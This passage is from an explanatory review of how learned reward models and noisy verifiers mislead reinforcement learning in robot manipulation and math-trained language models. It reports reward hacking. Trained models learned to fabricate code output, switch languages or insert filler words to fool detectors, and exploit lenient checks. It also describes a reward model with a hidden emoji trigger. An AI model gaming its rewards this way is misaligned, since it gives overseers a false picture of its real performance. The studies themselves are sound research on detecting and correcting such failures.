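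Luo and colleagues observed this collapse when they froze the diffusion network and trained only a selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. A selector can quickly concentrate on whichever sequence scores best. In two runs with GRPO and Robometer's scores, successes out of 64 attempts fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Selectors trained on the ground truth reached 54 and 58 successes, so the 24 sequences included some that open the right drawer.

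Someone who monitors the success rate would notice this collapse. The weaker regime is harder to detect because the success rate keeps rising.

### Predictions made before training

The explanation came after the drawer results, at least for Robometer's two main experiments, so Luo and colleagues used the stacking task to test the rule on cases where they did not yet know the outcome.

The initial stacking policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the target half the time and the decoy the other half. It mostly chose a cube by its position, and when Luo and colleagues swapped two cubes of similar colour, it kept reaching for the same place. A decoy stack therefore happens instead of a target stack, so the result depends on which of the two scores higher. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. The rule therefore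 predicted a problem only if the decoy was in the second position.

| Placement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, the ground-truth reward eliminated decoy stacks, so the increase came from Robometer's scores. In the third, the policy trained on both decoys with a single preference for position. Robometer gave blue decoy stacks only 0.17 on average, which made the second position a bad choice overall. The policy therefore also stopped stacking the near-red decoy.

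To apply the rule, one must correctly judge which attempts compete with each other. In the second placement, decoy stacks averaged about 0.52 and all attempts together averaged 0.34. Anyone who compared decoy stacks with all attempts, as in the drawer task, would have predicted more decoy stacks, but training removed every one. Luo and colleagues could make the right comparison because they had studied how the initial policy chose its cube.

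They also compared the formula with 26 results from selector training, which covered both tasks and a third reward model. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures. For the drawer selectors trained with Robometer, the measured change had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. Neither of these two figures is precise because there were only five such runs.

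### A check before training

Because the rule uses only the initial policy's attempts, it can serve as a check on a reward model before any training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

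This check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If there is no simulator, a person can label the attempts from video. In the real robot's 120 attempts before training, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, successes 0.34 and all attempts together 0.10, so the check would have flagged the problem there too.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of initial policy, task set-up and reward. It flagged five, and in each of these the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the ground-truth reward did. In the other four, the learned reward produced no more than the ground-truth reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is a good record, but all nine involve the same two tasks, and four start from the same drawer policy. Most of the learned rewards had only three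 training runs each.

The check also requires someone to name the failure in advance. If a robot earned high scores by jamming its gripper into the middle drawer's handle, those attempts would count as "other failures", and the category's low average would hide their high scores. A person could look for such cases among the highest-scoring failures, but Luo and colleagues did not test how well that works.

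### Removing the reward for the wrong object

The rule suggests changing a flagged reward model's reward so that the robot earns nothing for moving an object the instruction doesn't name. Luo and colleagues do this with a re-rendered reward. After each attempt, they go back to the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames and return all unnamed objects to their starting positions. They then render the frames again and use Robometer to score the new images. If the robot pulled the upper drawer, the new frames show its arm moving back while the drawer stays where it was.

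This lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures on the initial policy's attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27, and hardly changed the scores for successes. The trained drawer policies then matched those trained on the ground truth. Their success rose by 14.1 points and their wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials.

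The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, so it can't score a robot's attempts during training in the real world. It also doesn't penalize the robot for disturbing other objects, so a robot that opens both drawers earns as much as one that opens only the correct drawer.

Several simpler remedies failed:

- Stopping early only limited the damage. In the warm-start runs, wrong-object failures were already rising at the first evaluation, a quarter of the way through training, and kept rising with success.
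- Luo and colleagues subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". Since Robometer gave higher scores for opening the middle drawer under both instructions, the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.19.
- They cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. But 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training on this rule reduced the successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

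Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier for the drawer task on 384 attempts labeled by the simulator. Training the warm start on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying that output by Robometer's score gave no measurable further benefit. However, a classifier like this needs new labels for every task.

### How accurate would a reward model have to be?

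The check covers only failures the initial policy already commits, and training can lead to new ones. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a sufficiently accurate reward model could still guarantee a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

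Their answer begins with a positive result. If the data for testing the reward model include every possible action in every situation, then some level of average error is low enough to keep regret below any chosen limit L. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient level:

error < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of total reward / range of single rewards) × (probability of the rarest case) × L

The error is measured as a fraction of the true reward's range, and γ is the discount. The total reward can vary by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much as a single reward, so the first two factors together never exceed 1/√2. If the rarest combination of situation and action makes up one millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the error has to be below about 0.00000007. No one could verify an error that small for a robot with a camera. Fluri and colleagues also prove that the true limit is at most √2 times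 the one the formula gives.

But they also show that, for any fixed error, many realistic datasets allow large regret. A dataset allows it if some bad policy stays almost entirely within cases that are rare in the data. A reward model could then give very high rewards in those cases and be right everywhere else, with almost no effect on its average error. Fluri's example is a chatbot whose reward model correctly penalizes harmful answers in ordinary text but rewards them when a cat emoji replaces every space.

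A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem in general, because a high enough reward can outweigh it. But Robometer's scores, unlike those of some reward models, are capped at 1, which limits the damage. With a β of 0.3, the growth rule implies that no outcome could become more than exp(1/0.3), or about 28, times as common as before.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the test, but not how often training produces one, and Fluri calls them weak evidence about current methods. In the drawer experiments, by contrast, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, so the error was already present in ordinary test data but hidden by the averaging. Regret wouldn't have exposed it either. Regret under the ground-truth reward fell during training because the robot opened the right drawer more often, and that reward is the same for opening the wrong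 drawer as for doing nothing.

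## Verifiers that sometimes misjudge an answer

A language model trained on mathematics problems usually gets its reward from a verifier, which compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Comparing two answers is much simpler than judging a robot from video, but verifiers still reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, even when the key is correct.

### How verifiers go wrong

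A rule-based verifier is an ordinary program. Cai and colleagues use one that finds the last answer the model put in a box, as the prompt requires, and checks whether it equals the answer key as a number or fraction. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a correct one in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 instead of 1/3 or an answer written in a sentence. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of math verifiers, found that these false negatives become more common as the policy gets stronger.

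A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. It handles unusual forms of answers better than rules do, but irrelevant wording can mislead it. Cai and colleagues cite a study that measured false positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for answers that opened with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that model-based verifiers are more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training, so the reward can rise without a matching rise in real performance. The paper recommends rules where they work well and a combination of rules and a model elsewhere. It also found that verifiers that output only a label or score are much harder to mislead than ones that generate text.

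### Measured error rates

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) turned the scores of three publicly available reward models into verdicts of right or wrong, then measured the error rates of those verdicts. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and APPS is a set of programming tasks.

| Reward model | Task | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
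| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

The researchers made the wrong answers in this test by changing numbers in correct answers or inserting bugs into them. A policy's own mistakes may be harder or easier to spot, so the false positive rates during training could differ from those in the table.

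Cai and colleagues cite a finding that over 38% of the answers rejected by one rule-based verifier were correct. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, also depends on how many correct answers the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts 40 of 100 answers, all of them correct, and 38% of the 60 it rejects are also correct. It has then rejected about 23 of 63 correct answers, a false negative rate of 36%. If it instead accepts 80 answers, again all correct, and 38% of the 20 it rejects are correct, the false negative rate is only 9%.

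### What the errors do to the advantage

Suppose a policy answers a share s of its attempts correctly, and the verifier errs at random with fixed rates. By Cai and colleagues' formula, introduced earlier, the average reward is

m = false positive rate + J × s

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). A correct answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate, so after GRPO's normalization their average advantages are

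correct answer: (1 − false negative rate − m) / σ

wrong answer: (false positive rate − m) / σ

Rad and colleagues show in *Rate or Fate?* that the difference between them is J/σ. The table compares a perfect verifier with one that has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate.

| Correct answers | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with the noisy verifier | Share of the gap that remains |
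|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |

The noise does the most harm on problems that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. With a perfect verifier, rewards hardly vary on such problems, so GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, and random errors make that standard deviation much larger.

Rad and colleagues then work out how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during training with learning rate η:

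rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. It appears once because there is then little to compare, and again because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the parameters change. All the other factors are positive except J, so its sign decides the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong answers die out.
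- If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving.
- If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

In this model, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. A policy that never produces a correct answer can't learn at any J. Clipping makes no difference when updates are small.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as long as with a perfect verifier, but their estimate leaves out the change in σ. By the same reasoning, training at J = 0.7 would take 1.4 times as long, yet the table, which also uses J = 0.7, shows that less than half of the gap remains at a success rate of 5%.

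### A test with flipped verdicts

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the results of software tests as the ground truth and flipped some of them at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps each, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

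| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results clearly support the prediction about the sign of J. Lowering J from 0 to −0.1 was enough to destroy the model's ability to solve the problems. The claim that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged remains untested, because the noisy runs were still less accurate than the noise-free run when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended.

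With a KL penalty, the policy instead settles where the pull of the rewards balances the penalty, and noise weakens that pull. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this makes the final accuracy strictly lower than with exact rewards. The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the penalty's weight, β. If the policy starts at 20% accuracy and β is 1, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 68% with exact rewards and about 50% with error rates of 10% and 20%. If β is 0.001, the value in Cai and colleagues' experiments, both accuracies are close to 100%.

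### Which error is worse at the same J

In the two settings with J = 0.3, accuracy was 1.4 points lower with false positives than with false negatives, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. They cite their theory as support. It predicts that the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as 1/t² over training time t if there are no false negatives, and as 1/t otherwise. But 1/t² is faster, so this part of the theory predicts better results for the verifier with only false positives, contrary to the experiment.

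The formula J/σ explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, the verifier with only false negatives rewards about 4% of answers, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. The verifier with only false positives rewards about 74%, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68.

These figures assume very large groups. With groups of eight, about 73% of the groups in the false-negative setting would contain no reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them. Repeating the calculation with this group size gives gaps of about 0.75 and 0.60, which fits the small difference in accuracy.

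The advantage of false negatives disappears at a success rate of 50%, where both settings have the same σ, and reverses above that. At 90%, the large-group gap is 0.68 with false negatives and 1.76 with false positives. As with a single wrong label in a group of eight, false positives matter more on problems the policy usually fails, and false negatives matter more on problems it usually solves.

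In this theory, rewarding a wrong answer and failing to reward a right one are interchangeable only in their effect on the direction of learning, and only when the errors are random rather than systematic. Rad and colleagues kept the error rates fixed in their experiments, though their equations allow the rates to change during training.

### When the error depends on the answer

Egashira and colleagues dropped the assumption that a verifier's errors are random. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO. The models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an exact verifier. The researchers then introduced faults into the verifier, one at a time.

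| Fault in the verifier | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stalls below the exact verifier's level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the exact verifier's level |
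| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The policies learned to avoid the systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected correct answers in English, its false negative rate was close to 100% at first. One model, Qwen, then switched to Chinese, while the other, OLMo, inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both could then earn rewards for correct sums.

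Systematic false positives had the opposite effect, because the policies learned to trigger them. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned a reward, so training no longer pushed the model to be more exact.

The two keywords led to different results because the model answered differently with each. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and then made up the output, since it couldn't run the code.

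The "python" result contradicts the rule that a positive J leads to learning. This verifier accepted every correct answer, so its false negative rate was zero and J could not be negative. But as in the hidden drawer example, the faulty behaviour earned more reward. Code always received a reward of 1, while ordinary answers initially received it only about 20% of the time. Switching to code was also easier than learning to add long decimals reliably.

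To predict which triggers do this damage, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, according to the exact verifier, of the answers that contain it. They tested many three-token phrases as triggers. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and phrases with a positive one tended to make training stall. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before causing harm. A researcher can estimate both frequency and conditional advantage before training, but only with an exact verifier and some idea of what the trigger might be.

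The researchers halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, so that it allowed either overestimates or underestimates but not both. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed them to err in the accepted direction.

Using the exact verifier at one step in ten mostly prevented the stalls. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second step, which would save little if exact verification is expensive.

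### Undoing random errors

If the errors are random and someone knows their rates, it is possible to correct the rewards on average. Cai and colleagues call their method the backward correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, a reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The verifier accepts a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so the averages are

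correct answer: 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) = 1

wrong answer: 0.1 × 1.29 + 0.9 × (−0.14) = 0

These are the rewards that a perfect verifier would give. Each verdict is still as likely to be wrong, and the corrected rewards are more spread out than the originals, increasingly so as J gets smaller. Overestimating the error rates also exaggerates the rewards. With estimates of 20% and 30%, the averages in this example would be 1.2 and −0.2.

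### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The backward correction multiplies every reward by the same number and adds the same constant, and GRPO's normalization removes both. Suppose the verifier rewards two of eight answers. The raw rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so a rewarded answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73. The corrected rewards have a mean of 0.214 and a standard deviation of 0.619, so a rewarded answer has an advantage of 1.071/0.619, which is also 1.73.

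Cai and colleagues point this out and therefore don't divide by the group's standard deviation. They subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group, and if they rescale the result, they use a fixed or slowly changing number. The correction then makes each update 1/J times as large as with raw rewards under the same normalization, or 1.43 times in the example. Egashira and colleagues say the correction effectively changes the learning rate. The correction also gives the rewards more weight relative to the KL penalty, which stays the same.

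El Mansouri and colleagues keep the division by the standard deviation, but estimate what the standard deviation would be with exact rewards. To do this, they calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that comes from the verifier's random errors. This does more than change the learning rate, because no single learning rate can repair a loss that varies with difficulty. In the earlier table, noise left 70% of the gap on problems of medium difficulty but only 36% to 45% on very easy and very hard ones. The variance estimate is rough for a small group and can be negative, in which case they replace it with a small positive number.

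### A correction that needs only the false negative rate

False positive rates are often hard to estimate, so Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that doesn't use them. It replaces the advantage with a weight:

- rewarded answer: the false negative rate
- unrewarded answer: the false negative rate − 1

At a false negative rate of 20%, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7, or −J. On average, then, correct answers contribute nothing to the update, and wrong ones become less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, this makes correct answers more likely.

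Both weights equal the reward minus 0.8, so the forward correction amounts to replacing the group's average with a fixed baseline. A constant baseline does not change the average direction of a simple policy-gradient update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, but it does change individual updates. If all eight answers in a group get a reward of 0, standard GRPO does nothing, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely. The constant's limited effect may explain why the results barely changed when the researchers deliberately used a wrong false negative rate.

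To estimate that rate during training, they use an appeals mechanism:

1. The rule-based verifier checks every answer.
2. The system sends each rejected answer, with a probability of 10%, to TinyV, a small language model that serves as a second verifier.
3. It multiplies the number of verdicts that TinyV overturns by ten, which estimates the total number of missed correct answers.
4. It divides this estimate by the sum of the estimate and the number of accepted answers.
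5. It averages the result with earlier estimates, because the rate changes as the policy learns.

For example, suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,024 answers and reject 624. About 62 of the rejected answers, a tenth, go to TinyV, which overturns 15 verdicts. This gives an estimate of 150 correct answers that the rules rejected, and a false negative rate of 150/550, or 27%. The method assumes that the rules never accept a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right. If TinyV accepts wrong answers, the estimate is too high.

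### Did the corrections work?

Cai and colleagues first added random errors at rates of 10% and 20%. Both corrections brought accuracy close to the level reached by training on exact rewards. The researchers then trained four models with real verifiers. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition and other mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem.

| Source of rewards | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B |
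|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rules | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language model as judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rules with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Rules with appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The rules alone did better than the language model judge in every case, and the judge's rewards left Llama worse than before training. Appeals without the correction also did worse than the rules alone for three of the four models. They restored rewards to some correct answers, but TinyV may also have added false positives. With the forward correction, accuracy was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rules alone. The gain was less consistent when the models had eight attempts per problem, where the rules alone did slightly better for Qwen 1.5B and Llama.

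In another test, Cai and colleagues made the errors depend on the answer's format. The false positive rate was 20%, and the false negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen 1.5B's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for every format. The backward correction raised accuracy to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. These gains are hard to attribute to the corrections alone, because the corrected runs also dropped GRPO's usual normalization, and no run used raw rewards with the new normalization.

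El Mansouri and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With random errors of 10% and 20%, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.4% to 71.2% for one small model and from 59.8% to 71.0% for another. The second model reached only 65.7% with exact rewards, so undoing the noise can't explain all of its gain. The researchers suggest that the correction has a regularizing effect, but the larger updates may have suited this model better.

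With real reward models instead of random errors, the correction raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points under Dr. GRPO. For standard GRPO, the researchers also tested the backward correction with the usual normalization, which should give the same result as no correction. With one reward model, however, accuracy was 76.5% without the correction and 72.8% with it. This 3.7-point difference is probably due to chance, so the 2.7-point gain from their full method in the same comparison is weak evidence.

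### Earlier work on perturbed rewards

The backward correction comes from research on noisy labels in ordinary supervised learning. Wang, Liu and Li brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2020, with a method that Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) describe in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*. It handles any fixed number of reward values. A table called a confusion matrix lists how often each true reward turns into each observed one, and inverting the matrix gives the corrected rewards. With the two rewards 0 and 1 and error rates of 10% and 20%, the corrected values x and y have to satisfy

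0.9x + 0.1y = 0

0.2x + 0.8y = 1

The solution is x = −0.14 and y = 1.29, as in the backward correction.

Chen and colleagues note that this method needs a separate estimate of the confusion matrix, can't handle continuous rewards, and doesn't account for similar situations tending to have similar rewards. They instead train a network to predict the distribution of observed rewards from the situation, the action and the next situation. They divide the range of possible rewards into intervals and replace the observed reward with one based on the most likely interval. Another version determines the number of intervals during training. Their methods had the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 tests on simulated tasks, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

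This approach pools many noisy observations of similar situations and assumes that the noise depends only on the true reward. It would do little to correct a rule-based verifier that can't recognise 12/36 as 1/3, because the verifier rejects that answer every time, and a network trained on its verdicts would learn to reject it too.

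## Training on wrong answer keys

If the answer key for a problem lists 15 and the correct answer is 12, even a flawless verifier rejects 12 in every form and rewards 15 every time. The policy can't get a correct answer accepted by rewriting it in another form, as it can by writing 1/3 when a verifier doesn't recognise 12/36.

On that problem the false negative rate is 100%, so J equals minus the false positive rate. J is negative if the policy sometimes answers 15 and zero if it never does. Random grading errors average out over many attempts, but a wrong key misgrades the same answers every time. The policy can therefore learn to solve that problem only from other problems.

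### Active and inactive labels

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference answer active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. Suppose a policy answers the problem above eight times, giving 12 four times, 15 twice and other numbers twice. With the active answer 15 in the key, GRPO gives each 15 an advantage of +1.73 and every other answer −0.58, including the four correct ones, which trains the policy to get the problem wrong. If the key contained an inactive answer such as 7,301 and no answer matched it, all eight rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

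Strictly, an inactive label is one the model has zero probability of producing, but a language model gives almost any answer some small probability. In practice, the effect depends on how often the model samples the wrong reference. A wrong reference with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, but if it appears once in a group, it receives the +2.65 of a lone success, which makes it more likely to appear again.

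Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 800 mathematics problems, some with wrong answer keys. Some of the wrong keys, called inactive labels, were strings the model was unlikely to write. For the others, called active labels, they picked a wrong answer during training from those the model had just generated. Active labels are harsher than an ordinary wrong key, which stays the same and may stop appearing among the model's answers as it improves.

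The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The model scored 24.8% before training.

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Accuracy rose by more than 11 points even when 90% of the labels were inactive and only 80 usable problems remained. When 90% of the labels were active, the model ended up worse than it started.

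An inactive label has nearly the same effect as deleting the problem, so the gap between the columns estimates the harm from rewarding wrong answers. The gap is 6.3 points at 10%, 0.6 at 50% and 14.5 at 90%. This uneven pattern suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run. On three tests of science and general academic knowledge, the gap grew more steadily, from 4 points at 10% to 8 at 50% and 26 at 90%.

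### How correct keys help on the other problems

Early in training, accuracy rose almost as fast on the problems with wrong keys as on the rest, and only later did it lag behind. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all problems share. An update that strengthens correct algebra on one problem can also strengthen it on another. In their model, the correct answer gains on the wrong reference when this quantity is positive:

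κ × (1 − ρ) × G_c − ρ × G_n

Here ρ is the share of wrong keys, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong keys. The coupling κ measures how much learning a correct answer on one problem helps on another. The tipping point is at

ρ = κG_c / (κG_c + G_n)

If the advantages are equally large, the policy tolerates up to 50% wrong keys when κ is 1, but only 20% when κ is 0.25. The model assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong reference. It also has no term for mistakes that transfer between problems, as they might if many wrong keys came from the same algebra error.

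### Tolerance depends on the model

A model that already knows a subject well should have a higher κ on that subject, because its correct solutions use skills it can reuse. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found results that fit this idea in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph problems. The graph problems were computer-generated puzzles that rarely appear in the text language models learn from, such as finding the largest island on a grid.

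For each model and subject, Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. To corrupt a problem, they sampled 96 more answers from the model and made the most common wrong one the new key. At least at first, then, the model sometimes gives that wrong answer and is rewarded for it. Most runs used 2,048 problems.

When up to 30% of the answer keys were wrong, most models did about as well as with correct keys. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Llama got clearly worse in mathematics and science from 50% onwards, as did Qwen on graph problems. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong keys, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the correct ones.

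The less tolerant models also tended to reach their maximum training reward sooner. When trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama 3B came within 1% of its maximum after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, took 302. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing answers. They used another language model, OpenAI's o3, to check whether the written reasoning supported the final answer. Among correct mathematics answers, o3 found such support much less often for Llama.

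To test whether earlier training was the cause, researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. This version improved the most when 70% of the answer keys were wrong. Fine-tuning on just the final solutions to the same problems gave modest gains after the mathematical text, and neither kind of fine-tuning helped much without it. This is stronger evidence for the effect of earlier training than the comparison between Qwen and Llama, because those models differ in many other ways.

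### When wrong rewards raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys made entirely of the model's own incorrect answers. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by up to 24 points and came within 5 points of the accuracy reached with correct keys, according to a summary by Zhu and Kang in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Rewards given at random also raised Qwen's scores. Other model families often did not show the same gains.

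Random rewards have a J of 0, so they can't teach the model which answers are correct. Several explanations of the gains don't require it to learn that:

- Format. Even with a wrong key, only boxed answers can earn a reward. A model that often forgets the box will score higher once it stops forgetting.
- Memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that Qwen had already seen in its earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how training switches the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.
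- Clipping. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads its probability over different outputs. If the policy concentrates on its favourite answers and these are usually correct, it will score higher on single attempts without having learned any mathematics.

These explanations can all be true at once. The format explanation does not cover purely random rewards, because an answer without a box is just as likely to receive them.

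### Some of the wrong answers were correct

Zhu and Kang offer another explanation for the result with incorrect keys. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand, and 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the verifier had marked an equivalent form of the correct answer as wrong.

Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem, a program compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed. They removed the problems with a match, which were 16.4% of the set, and kept the other 12,769. If only 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were in fact correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The filter may therefore have missed some correct answers, although Zhu and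 Kang found no mistakes when they checked 100 of GPT-5's final judgements by hand.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the cleaned set of wrong answers than when trained on correct keys. It scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two groups of American competition problems, AIME and AMC. The average drop in accuracy across the tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%. Rewarding any boxed answer worked at least as well as rewarding the wrong answers, which supports the format explanation.

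The model earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong keys than on the correct ones. Active labels should have this effect, since the wrong keys contained answers the model already tended to give. After training on them, the model still did better than before when given one attempt per problem. When given several attempts, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than before training, so it apparently could no longer find some solutions it had been able to find.

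Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 were even worse keys. After two passes through the data, accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. Most of these labels should have been inactive and therefore harmless. But when nearly every group has no reward, a rare match has a large influence, because one match among 16 answers gets an advantage of +3.87. A policy that guesses small whole numbers will match more often than one that works out the problem. Zhu and Kang don't test this explanation. Their set also had no correct keys to counteract such guessing, whereas Yang and colleagues always kept at least 10% of the keys correct.

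### Five improved algorithms

Zhu and Kang also tested whether five newer algorithms would do better than GRPO when trained with 50% wrong keys. The five included Dr. GRPO, Cai and colleagues' forward correction with the true error rate, and a method that discards groups with identical rewards. None beat GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO trained on correct keys.

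At a false negative rate of 50%, the forward correction gives every unrewarded answer a weight of −0.5, including the correct answer when the key is wrong. Discarding groups with identical rewards doesn't help either, because it removes only the inactive labels.

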